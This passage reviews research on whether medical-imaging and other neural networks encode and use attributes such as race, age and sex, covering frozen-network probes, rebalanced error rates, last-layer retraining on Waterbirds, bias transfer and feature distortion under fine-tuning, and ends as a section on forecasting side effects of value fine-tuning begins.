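The finding that networks can predict race from X-rays was alarming because earlier studies had found that diagnostic networks misclassified Black patients as healthy more often than White patients. Gichoya and colleagues combined these findings and wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability". But they acknowledge that they measured no new disparities. A network's success at predicting race shows that X-rays contain the information, but not whether or how a network trained to detect disease uses it.

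The preprint had come closer to testing this. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and then trained a new last layer to predict race. The new layer scored 0.80 for Asian patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.86 for Black patients. They concluded that such models probably learn cues related to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making". The journal version left this experiment out of its main text and tables but kept a similar conclusion.

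### Reading race through a frozen network

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) replied in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* that the frozen-network test can't support that conclusion. They describe three ways two tasks, such as recognising colours and recognising shapes, can be related. The tasks may need different features, so that a network trained on colour retains nothing useful about shape. The tasks may need the same features but weight them differently. Or the answers may be correlated, so that solving one task partly solves the other.

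Two tasks can use the same features with different weights. Suppose a network represents each object by two numbers, x₁ and x₂. An object is red if x₁ + x₂ is above zero and round if x₁ − x₂ is above zero, and all four combinations of colour and shape are equally common. A new head trained on these features would recognise shape perfectly, but shape doesn't help predict colour, and the colour head doesn't use it. The frozen-network test gives a positive result anyway, as it would if shape and colour were correlated. Glocker and colleagues compare the frozen-network test to a diagnostic test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

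They then ran the test on networks that we would not expect to have learned about race. One had been trained only to classify everyday photographs, and another had random weights. The table shows how well a new layer predicted race on CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from Stanford.

| What the frozen network had learned | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
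| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race was as easy to read from the photograph network as from the disease network, so these scores are no evidence that learning to detect disease made the network encode race. Race was much easier to read from a network trained on disease, sex and race together, with scores about 0.17 higher on average.

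Race may simply leave traces in basic image features. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cites a study that identified race from the distribution of grey levels, without any information about where in the image they occurred. More recent encoders show the same pattern. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), probes predicted race from CheXpert images with a score of 0.76 using DINOv2, an encoder trained on ordinary images, and 0.78 using RAD-DINO, which was trained on chest X-rays.

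However, the comparison doesn't show that the disease network ignores race. A disease head could use information about race whether it came from disease training or from generic image features. The photograph network shows that the test can't tell us whether a network uses the information, and Glocker and colleagues needed only that point for their reply.

### Error rates on a rebalanced test set

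If disease networks use race, their errors might show it. Glocker and colleagues used one decision threshold for all patients, set to give an overall false positive rate of 20 percent, and compared that rate across groups. They studied two outputs, "no finding" and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). For "no finding", a false positive is a sick patient whom the network classifies as healthy.

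The researchers suspected that some differences came from the makeup of the groups. For example, Black patients in CheXpert were on average five to eight years younger than White and Asian patients, and the network tended to give younger patients higher scores for "no finding". So they resampled the test sets to make the racial groups equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence. The figures below are false positive rates in percent. The MIMIC-CXR collection comes from a Boston hospital.

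| Output and dataset | White, original | Black, original | White, rebalanced | Black, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, CheXpert | 20 | 23 | 20 | 20 |
| No finding, MIMIC-CXR | 19 | 25 | 20 | 21 |
| Pleural effusion, CheXpert | 21 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 22 | 15 | 22 | 16 |

Rebalancing removed the gap for "no finding" in CheXpert and most of it in MIMIC-CXR. Testing each network on the other hospital's X-rays had left the gaps largely unchanged. Both results suggest that the composition of the test sets caused most of the gap for "no finding". Equal error rates don't prove that the network doesn't use race, since an effect of race could offset some other difference between the groups, but they leave no disparity for such an effect to explain.

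The gap for effusion remained after rebalancing. The networks found 72 percent of effusions in Black patients and 78 percent in White patients in CheXpert, and 80 and 85 percent in MIMIC-CXR. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the networks are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. This is true in CheXpert, where the AUROC was 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients. In MIMIC-CXR it was 0.90 and 0.89, so the network distinguished patients with effusion from those without it at least as well among Black patients. The gap there arose only because the shared threshold produced a different balance of missed cases and false alarms in each group.

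The published version, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, also examines the main directions of variation in the CheXpert network's representation. It reports that the first principal component separated sick from healthy patients but did not differ significantly between Black and White patients (p = 0.42). The network's effusion scores did differ between the two groups (p = 0.00025), so the head evidently responds to something outside that component, much as the two-answer network in an earlier section computed its hard feature from a small part of the variance.

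That something need not be race, since effusions might look different in the two groups, or doctors might have diagnosed them less reliably in one. The researchers name systematic misdiagnosis as a possible source of error in the labels. They found no strong evidence that the networks use race, but say their methods could miss a weak effect.

### Models that encode more are less fair

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 3,456 networks that they had trained on MIMIC-CXR. The networks covered four diagnostic tasks, four attributes (age, race, sex, and sex combined with race), six training methods and a range of settings. They used the frozen-network test to measure how strongly each network encoded an attribute. The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients the network missed.

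Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly had larger gaps. In the five cases Yang and colleagues highlight, the correlation ranged from 0.59 (sex and pneumothorax, or air around the lung) to 0.82 (age and "no finding"), and was 0.71 for race and effusion. They note that a network may encode an attribute without using it, but they take the correlations as a sign that the networks use demographic information as a shortcut.

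A common cause could produce the same correlations. The networks differed in settings such as the learning rate. Settings that let a network fit the training data more closely could make age easier to read from its features and also make it reproduce other differences between old and young patients in that data. Both measures would then rise together even if no head read age. Yang and colleagues excluded networks with poor diagnostic accuracy, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

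The correlation may still help a hospital choose a network, which it often has to do before anyone has tested the candidates on local patients. Yang and colleagues compared selection rules across 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. On average, picking the network that encoded the attribute least gave smaller fairness gaps on the new data than picking the one with the smallest gap on the original data. Fairness did not transfer reliably. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, networks that were fairer on the original data tended to be less fair elsewhere.

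The reported p-value for the comparison between the two rules is about 10⁻⁹³, but the test appears to have compared 1,000 resamplings of the same 42 results. If so, the p-value greatly overstates the evidence. Only one of the five external datasets, CheXpert, records race, so at most 8 of the 42 combinations involve race. The selection rule has better support for age and sex than for race.

Yang and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to read the attribute from the representation while the first is trained to prevent this. Of the six training methods, it gave the smallest average gaps on new data. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) rotated, sheared and otherwise distorted the training images, which made race harder to read from the disease network and reduced racial disparities in its error rate by about 5 percent. But both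 methods change the whole encoder, including how it handles everything else in the image, so a fairer network doesn't show whether the original one used race.

### Turning the encoding up and down

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, addressed the common-cause problem by controlling how strongly a disease network encoded age. They gave the network a second head that predicted age. During training, the error from this head could push the shared encoder to represent age more clearly or, with the sign reversed, less clearly. By varying the size of the push, they produced 125 networks that differed in how well a new head could predict age from their representations.

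For effusion, networks that encoded age more strongly tended to be slightly less fair (a rank correlation of 0.22 in magnitude). When the researchers dropped patients from the training data so that those with effusion were about 11 years older on average than those without, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they instead matched the two groups' ages, the correlation was no longer significant.

They also compared networks trained on these two altered datasets that encoded age about equally well, with average errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The frozen-network test would have given them similar scores. But accuracy varied with age by about 47 percent per decade of life in the networks trained on the biased data, and by 1.6 percent in those trained on the matched data.

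The method also gives the best evidence in this group of studies that encoding race can affect a classifier's errors. On CheXpert, networks that encoded race more strongly had larger differences in error rates between racial groups when detecting an enlarged heart (correlation 0.47). Some of the fairer networks diagnosed as accurately as the original. In a skin-disease model, by contrast, changing how strongly age was encoded did not significantly affect the disparity between age groups, even though age was easy to read from the model's representation and the model detected a much smaller share of acne cases in older patients.

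Brown and colleagues set the encoding strength themselves, so a common cause is a less plausible explanation for their result than for the correlations in Yang and colleagues' study. They show that, with this data and architecture, training the encoder to represent race tends to make the errors less equal. They say the test detects an effect but doesn't measure its size. It also doesn't identify which diagnoses a particular trained network would change if the patient's race were different.

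### What removing an attribute costs

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, worked with finished encoders. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data for others to reuse, here as a frozen encoder under a new head. They tested six of them on 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, with ten findings to detect and 24 patient attributes: age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 other medical conditions. For each combination, they did the following:

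1. Train a linear head to detect the finding from the embeddings, and record its AUROC.
2. Use linear regression to predict the embeddings from the attribute, and subtract the prediction from each embedding.
3. Train a new linear head on what is left.
4. Subtract the new AUROC from the old one. Kim and colleagues call the difference the dependence on the attribute.

| Attribute | AUROC of a linear probe | Average dependence |
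|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Probes read sex more easily than any other attribute, but removing it had almost no effect. Removing heart failure had the largest effect, though it was harder to read than sex. Race ranked 14th of the 24 attributes in dependence. Age, which probes also read well, ranked third at 0.012, so a classifier can also depend on a strongly encoded attribute.

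The strength of an attribute's association with a finding predicted dependence far better than how easy the attribute was to read. Kim and colleagues measured the association by the odds ratio. If 60 of 100 patients with heart failure have fluid in the lungs, their odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 20 of 100 patients without heart failure have it, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.25, or 6. A ratio of 1 means no association. The absolute value of the ratio's logarithm explained 50.6 percent of the variance in dependence. For the yes-or-no attributes, adding the probe's AUROC explained only another 0.6 percent.

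Part of this relationship is built into the method. After step 2, patients with and without heart failure have practically the same average embedding, so any linear head must give both groups practically the same average score. But if fluid in the lungs is much more common in patients with heart failure, a good detector should give them higher scores on average. Removing the attribute will therefore hurt performance whenever attribute and finding are strongly associated, even if the original head used only the fluid. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that dependence doesn't distinguish an attribute from the image features that accompany it. The order of the attributes was also nearly identical across all six encoders (rank correlations of 0.97 or more), which we would expect if the measure mostly reflects the data.

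### Keeping the head or training a new one

The low figure for race has a different problem. In step 3, Kim and colleagues replace the original head with a new one that can compensate for whatever they removed. If the original head relied on race but other features could support the same predictions, the new head would use those features and the AUROC would hardly fall. A test of what the original head relied on has to keep that head. Elazar and colleagues did this in their main experiments on grammar, where BERT's existing output layer could not adapt to the removal.

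It also has to measure more than AUROC. In an invented example, the embedding has two numbers, a disease signal and a group value of +1 or −1. The original head adds half the group value to the signal to get a score, and the system diagnoses effusion when the score is above 1.

| Patient | Signal | Group | Original score | Score without group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with effusion | 1.2 | −1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
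| 2, with effusion | 1.4 | +1 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 3, healthy | 0.2 | −1 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4, healthy | 0.0 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Both sick patients score above both healthy ones before and after the removal, so the AUROC is 1 both times and the measured dependence on group is zero. But the original head does use group, because it misses patient 1 with the group value and would make the diagnosis without it. Retraining would hide this, since a new head could reach the same AUROC from the signal alone.

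Foundation models are built so that developers can train new heads on them, and a developer may want to know how much accuracy she would lose by removing race first. Retraining a head answers that question, and Kim and colleagues found that she would lose very little. The remaining features can support nearly the same accuracy, whether or not the heads already in use rely on race.

The removal is also only linear. After it, a small neural network could still predict sex from the embeddings at 0.97 and race at 0.91, better than the linear probes had done before the removal. The linear heads in this study could not use this remaining information directly, but a nonlinear head or a fine-tuned model might. Kim and colleagues therefore limit their claim to linear use. When they repeated the test with a nonlinear removal for five attributes, sex and race again had the smallest effects, about a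 fifth of the effect of heart failure, though not zero.

### A gap that the removal could hardly have closed

Kim and colleagues also measured how much diagnostic AUROC differed between racial groups. Across nine models and ten findings, AUROC was on average 0.069 higher for the best-served of four groups than for the worst-served. In the six main models, removing race information changed this gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. They conclude that dependence on race is separate from unequal performance, and that the gap doesn't come from race information that a linear method can remove.

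The experiment is weaker support for this than it seems. Step 2 subtracts the same vector, c, from the embedding of every patient in a racial group. A linear head with weights w then scores each of them w·z − w·c instead of w·z. Every score in the group shifts by the same amount, so their order and the AUROC within the group stay the same. Only the retraining in step 3 could alter the gap. In the invented case, too, the AUROC within each group is 1 throughout, although the head treats the groups differently. The near-constant gap is therefore roughly what we should expect from the algebra, however much or little the original head used race.

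Kim and colleagues say that the 0.069 gap partly reflects estimation error and doesn't show that one group is systematically worse off. Subtracting the lowest of four estimates from the highest gives a positive number even when all the differences are noise, and some of the groups were small, which makes their estimates noisier. Averaged over models and findings, the groups' AUROCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767.

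### Whether the results conflict

The findings of Yang and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues appear to conflict over whether encoding drives unfairness, most clearly for CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that CheXzero missed disease more unevenly across groups than three radiologists did, and that a new head could recognise Black patients from its embeddings at 0.78. They suggest that the encoding could explain the bias. Kim and colleagues tested the same model and found a dependence on race of only 0.0013.

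These findings are compatible because the studies measured different disparities. Both studies by Yang's group compared how often a model missed disease at a fixed threshold, while Kim and colleagues' removal test measured AUROC, which involves no threshold. A head that lowers every Black patient's score by the same amount will miss more of their illnesses without changing how it ranks them relative to one another. Yang's group would detect this kind of disparity, but Kim and colleagues' test of the racial gap would not. Such disparities appear to be common. Glocker and colleagues mostly found shifts in error rates with little change in AUROC, and *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) traces such differences to the use of one decision threshold for all groups. Kim and colleagues also found gaps of 0.14 to 0.17 in false positive rates for age and race.

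The two studies also used different systems. Yang and colleagues (2024) trained each encoder for a specific diagnosis, so the training could shape what the encoder retained about race. Kim and colleagues fitted only a linear head to encoders that others had trained. An attribute could easily matter more in one setup than in the other, and Kim and colleagues leave open what happens after fine-tuning.

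The studies largely agree that classifiers use age. Age gave the strongest correlations in Yang and colleagues' networks and the third-largest dependence in Kim and colleagues' test, and Brown and colleagues could change its effect by changing the training data. Older patients have more of these diseases, so using age may partly be sound medicine. The evidence that classifiers use race is thinner. Brown and colleagues' experiment on enlarged hearts suggests that the classifier made some use of race in that setup. For effusion, the evidence is Yang and colleagues' correlation and the gap that remained after Glocker and colleagues' rebalancing, but both studies drew on the same public X-rays, so label errors could have affected both.

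To find out whether a particular effusion detector uses race, researchers would need to keep its trained head and threshold fixed, change only the race component of the representation, and count the diagnoses that change. This test would also need the controls described in the section on grammar. Black patients in these datasets are younger and have fewer recorded effusions, so a direction fitted to race may also encode some information about age and effusion. Estimating the direction from patients matched on age and effusion would reduce that risk.

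## Bird photographs: one set of features, different last layers

Most of the chest X-ray studies changed the representation, either by editing it or by training the encoder differently. Researchers working with bird photographs instead kept the encoder unchanged and replaced only the last layer, and many of the system's decisions changed.

### Birds on the wrong background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced Waterbirds, a benchmark made by pasting pictures of birds onto pictures of land or water. A network has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the make-up of the 4,795 training images.

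| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95 percent of these images. A classifier that used only the background would score 95 percent on similar images, but it would misclassify every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. Because these errors barely lower average accuracy, researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background, which would be zero for this classifier.

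### Replacing only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used this procedure:

1. Take ResNet-50, a common image network, with weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Train the whole network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest. The frozen encoder turns each image into 2,048 numbers.
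3. From the benchmark's separate validation images, keep all those in the smallest group and pick equally many at random from each of the other groups. In these roughly 500 images, the background gives no clue to the bird.
4. Fit a new linear layer that predicts the bird from the 2,048 numbers. There are more numbers than images, so add a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random selections, and average the weights.

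They did the same on three other benchmarks. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1 percent of the images show blond men. In MultiNLI, negation words tend to appear when two sentences contradict each other. In CivilComments, mentions of groups such as Muslims or women tend to appear in toxic comments. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Worst group, original layer | Worst group, new layer | Average, original layer | Average, new layer |
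|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the background usually indicates the correct label. A last layer that relies less on the background loses some accuracy on the photographs where that cue is right.

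Kirichenko and colleagues trained the new layer on extra images, which might explain part of the gain on Waterbirds. But when they used a balanced selection of the original training images instead, worst-group accuracy still reached 90.2 percent. The encoder therefore already contained the information needed to recognise the birds, and the original last layer gave the background too much weight.

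But that head also used the birds. In a related experiment, a network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 to 93.7 percent when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, without changing the network or its head. The score for a whole image was also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The head thus resembled head B in the hiring example, which added a contribution from group to a contribution from content.

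Fitting the new layer is the same operation as training a probe for bird type, except that the result becomes the system's head. A probe trained on balanced images is therefore a good predictor of how well a head fitted to balanced images can do. But it would not have shown that the original head, which takes the same 2,048 numbers as input, did 18 points worse on its worst group.

### Why the original head relied on the background

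Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested whether retraining helps by itself. They varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, both when training the whole network and when refitting the last layer. The effect of refitting depended mainly on the mix of examples used for the last layer. Refitting clearly improved worst-group accuracy only if the second set of images was better balanced than the first, and a less balanced second set made it worse. They had suspected that ordinary training pulls each class's representations together and so biases the last layer, but they found little sign of this within the usual length of training.

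A new last layer is also more likely to rely on features with a larger scale. As in the two-number network, using a smaller-scale feature takes larger weights, which training usually penalises.

In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage by whitening the features, which makes them all vary equally and removes the correlations between them. On Waterbirds, a head fitted to the whitened features had a worst-group accuracy 13.5 points higher than one fitted to the original features. Whitening required no information about the backgrounds. On MultiNLI, it made no clear difference, perhaps because negation is not a prominent feature there, or because a classifier needs negation to judge some sentences correctly.

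Newer models can also do much worse on some Waterbirds groups than on others, even without training on that dataset. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that a version of CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions, averaged 75.3 percent accuracy but only 47.2 percent on its worst group. Nobody had fitted a head to the unbalanced bird images, so that imbalance can't be the cause. The model may have learned similar associations from its original training images and captions.

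### What the encoder has to supply

A new head can only use the features the encoder provides. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by varying how the encoder was trained. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Encoder's training | Original head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| ImageNet, then Waterbirds without the two minority groups | 31.9 | 89.9 |
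| ImageNet only | none | 88.7 |
| Waterbirds only | 6.9 | 53.9 |

The encoder learned most of its useful bird features from ImageNet, before it was trained on Waterbirds. Without that earlier training, a new last layer did little better than guessing, which would give 50 percent. On CelebA, which has far more training images, a new last layer on an encoder trained from scratch still reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.0 percent.

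*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compared encoders by retraining the last layer of each network. One training method it tested, group DRO, concentrates on whichever group the network currently handles worst. With its original last layer, a network trained this way scored 90.6 percent on its worst Waterbirds group, while an ordinary network scored 68.8 percent. With retrained last layers, the group DRO network scored 90 percent and the ordinary one 91.1 percent. Group DRO had improved the last layer, but there was no sign that it had improved the encoder.

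The choice of encoder made a larger difference. A ConvNeXt network trained on a larger version of ImageNet reached 97.2 percent with a new head. A related ConvNeXt reached 94 percent when its encoder had not been trained on Waterbirds, and 94.3 percent when it had. But the larger ImageNet's labels include many of the benchmark's bird species, so Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a network learns features.

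Retraining the last layer fails when the encoder has learned almost nothing about the relevant feature. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture of a car or truck, and trained networks to identify the vehicle. When digit and vehicle always matched in training, the networks relied on the digit and scored zero on the worst group. Retraining the last layer then did about as well as using an encoder trained only on the digits, which reached 61.4 percent. When digit and vehicle matched in 99 or 95 percent of training images, the encoder learned the vehicles well enough for a new last layer to recognise them. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) describes a similar failure in theory, in which a two-layer network quickly learns the misleading feature and barely learns the relevant one.

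The way an encoder represents a feature can also limit how well the last layer uses it. Ordinary ImageNet networks tend to classify objects by texture, while people usually go by shape. When the two conflicted, ResNet-50 followed shape 21.4 percent of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0 percent by refitting the last layer on images with altered textures. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4 percent.

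Retraining the last layer helped less with medical images than with bird photographs. Izmailov and colleagues used a collection in which most X-rays that show a pneumothorax also show the chest drain used to treat it. A new last layer often brought little improvement. The researchers suggest that the original last layers already weighted the features well, but an encoder with poor features for untreated cases would produce the same result. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) also tested medical data and found that retraining could help the worst group but left the model susceptible to misleading cues.

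Balancing the groups doesn't balance everything within them. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), last-layer retraining did much worse on coloured digits when the mix of images within groups changed between training and testing. The paper also notes that Waterbirds mislabels three landbird species as waterbirds, so small differences between high scores on the benchmark mean little.

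### What a shared encoder passes on

If a head is so easy to correct, a biased encoder might do no harm as long as the developers' own data are clean. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, tested this by adding a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-18 on the altered collection and then adapted it to other image collections without the squares. Finally, they added the square to test images that the adapted network had classified correctly and counted how many it now got wrong.

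When they adapted the network by freezing the encoder and training a new last layer, the square caused more errors on every target collection than it did in networks whose original training data had been clean. When they fine-tuned the whole network instead, the effect was smaller but still present. Under full fine-tuning, the effect was weaker in most of the other architectures they tried, so the ResNet-18 results may overstate how much bias survives.

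The two methods differed more when the researchers tried to correct the problem by adding squares at random to the new training images, so that the square no longer predicted any class. Full fine-tuning removed the effect, but training a new head on the frozen encoder did not remove it completely. Perhaps the square altered so many of the frozen features that no linear layer could separate the classes without being affected by the square.

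The same happened with more natural biases. In one experiment, the original training pictures showed dogs with people and cats without them. After further training by either method on pictures without people, the network was still more likely to answer "dog" when a person was present. Salman and colleagues also overlaid a chain-link pattern, which ordinary ImageNet networks associate with fences, on images from a collection with no fence class. The pattern pushed the adapted networks towards particular answers, but had no such effect on networks trained from scratch on that collection.

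A linear classifier shows why clean data may leave an old bias in place. Each training step changes the weights by a multiple of a training input. Suppose the original weights are (1, 2), and the second number is zero in every new training input. Training can then change the first weight, but the second stays at 2 and still affects the score of any later input whose second number isn't zero.

Research on bias transfer has mostly concerned language models, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), and recent evidence on vision models is mixed. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) examined how much classifiers depend on where things appear in an image. It reports that fine-tuned models inherit some of this dependence from ImageNet training but have slightly less of it than models trained from scratch. An inherited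 bias can therefore be smaller than the one a network would have learned from the new data.

*SpurLens* (2025) trained linear classifiers on the image encoder of Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. The classifiers recognised objects less reliably without their usual surroundings, and the paper concludes that the encoder is partly responsible for the same weakness in the full model. But the gap in reliability shrank when the classifiers had more training data, although the encoder was the same. As with Waterbirds, some of the problem must therefore have come from how the classifiers learned to use the encoder's features.

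### Fine-tuning changes the encoder that the auditor measured

Fine-tuning may change a representation unevenly. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows how this happens in a linear network.

Here is a small version of the argument. The input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is their sum. The encoder computes z = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the head multiplies z by v. Earlier training has produced the ideal encoder, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. In the new training data, x₂ is always zero.

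If the developer freezes the encoder, the head learns v = 1 and the system is right for every input. If she fine-tunes the encoder too, starting with v = 0 and taking very small steps, training raises both v and b₁ until v × b₁ = 1, at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. But b₂ stays at 1, because no training example involves x₂. The system then computes about x₁ + 0.79x₂, which is right on all the training data but wrong whenever x₂ isn't zero. If the head started at v = 2 instead, the trained system would compute about x₁ + 1.82x₂.

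Fine-tuning does this damage because it changes the encoder and head together to fit the new data, but leaves the encoder's response to directions absent from that data unchanged. Kumar and colleagues prove that when a two-layer linear network starts with perfect features and a randomly initialised head, fine-tuning generally leaves errors outside the range of the training data, while training only a new head on the frozen encoder leaves none. If the original features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better within that range because it can correct them.

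Their experiments with deep networks showed the same tradeoff. On images like those used in training, fine-tuning averaged 85.1 percent accuracy, and training a new head on a frozen encoder averaged 82.9. On ten sets of images that differed from the training images, such as photographs given to a model trained on sketches, fine-tuning averaged 59.3 percent and the frozen encoder 66.2. Fine-tuning still did better on the two sets most similar to the training images.

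The theory also suggests a remedy, fitting the head first and fine-tuning afterwards. In the small example, v would start at 1 and nothing would need to change. In the experiments, this method averaged 85.7 percent on familiar images and 68.9 percent on shifted ones. It also changed the features far less. On one dataset of animals, ordinary fine-tuning moved the representations of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. Fitting the head first reduced these distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009. The distances under ordinary fine-tuning support the theory only loosely, because the representations of shifted images moved almost as much as those of familiar ones, whereas in the linear case unfamiliar directions don't move at all.

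Izmailov and colleagues tested how well new classifiers could predict the misleading attribute from a network's features before and after the network was trained on a task. On CelebA, gender became harder to predict in many of the networks as they learned to recognise hair colour. On Waterbirds, there was no consistent trend for the background. An auditor who had measured gender in the original encoder would often have overstated how well it could be predicted from the final one. She couldn't have applied a standard correction, because the change depended on the task and the network.

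Differences between encoders may also disappear. *From Global to Local* (2025) connected several versions of CLIP, which differed in social bias, each to a frozen language model. After further training, their representations converged, which weakened any link between the original bias and the bias of the final system. An audit that ranked the original versions by bias would have been little help in choosing between the finished systems.

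## Fine-tuned language models: forecasting behaviour from the original representation

Fine-tuning can distort an encoder's features, so a measurement of the original encoder may not describe the fine-tuned system. It might still predict how that system will behave. Developers would like such a forecast because they could make it before paying for fine-tuning. They could base it on the original representation alone or on both the representation and the fine-tuning data.

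### Which of two features a classifier adopts

As in the hiring example, the training data may not determine which of two features a classifier will use. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that the choice depends on how easily the model can learn each feature and how often the training examples separate them.

The research started from a puzzle about BERT. Probes could recover who did what to whom in a sentence with more than 90 percent accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning on natural language inference, BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer". It seemed to rely on the shortcut that a sentence usually follows from another with the same words, which was true for 90 percent of the training examples with this kind of overlap.

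Lovering and colleagues call the ease of learning a feature its extractability, and they measured it by description length. They divided labelled examples into blocks, trained the model to detect the feature in the first block, tested it on the next, added that block to the training data, and repeated this until the last block. Each label adds −log₂ p bits to the description length, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer. This is 1 bit if p is 0.5 and 0.15 bits if p is 0.9, so a feature that the model learns from few examples has a short description length. Relative extractability is the misleading feature's description length divided by the intended feature's, so it is above 1 when the intended feature is easier to learn.

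All the model's weights could change, unlike in ordinary probing, so the measure reflects how quickly the original model learns to detect a feature, not just how well the feature can be read from its fixed representation.

The researchers first trained small recurrent networks from scratch on lists of ten numbers, where the misleading feature was the presence of a 2. Initially, every training list had either both the intended and misleading features or neither. The researchers then replaced up to half of the lists with lists that had only the misleading feature, and therefore had the opposite label from lists with both. The table gives description lengths in thousands of bits.

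| Intended feature | Intended | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| The list contains a 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 176 | 0.42 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242 | 0.37 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 398 | 0.37 |

When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors once 0.1 percent of the training lists separated that feature from the shortcut. But it failed to learn to check whether the first and last numbers matched, even when a large share of the lists contradicted the shortcut.

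They then fine-tuned four pretrained language models, and a recurrent network built on fixed word vectors, to recognise grammatical sentences. They used 20 pairs of intended and misleading features. For example, "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not. A model could learn where the negation has to appear, or just check whether the sentence contains a negation.

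For each pair, they found the smallest share of separating examples at which the fine-tuned model was almost perfect. This share tended to be smaller when the intended feature was easier relative to the misleading one, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, −0.50 for GPT-2 and −0.58 for the recurrent network. When the intended feature was the easier one, the models tended to adopt it even when no training example separated the two.

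This forecast ranks tasks by how many corrective examples they will need. The researchers could have made it before fine-tuning, but they calculated the correlations afterwards and didn't test a prediction on new tasks. They also never changed a feature's extractability, and they don't claim that it causes the outcome.

The forecast is also partly a trial run of the final task. For the English sentences, the researchers measured the intended feature by training the model to tell sentences with both features from sentences with only the misleading one, which the final classifier also has to learn. This overlap can't explain the whole result, because they measured the misleading feature on a different distinction, and its description length alone correlated with the outcome at −0.71 for BERT and −0.73 for RoBERTa.

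### Values that shift together

Developers now often fine-tune language models to instil values such as honesty, and training on one value can change others. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast these side effects. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and avoiding padding.

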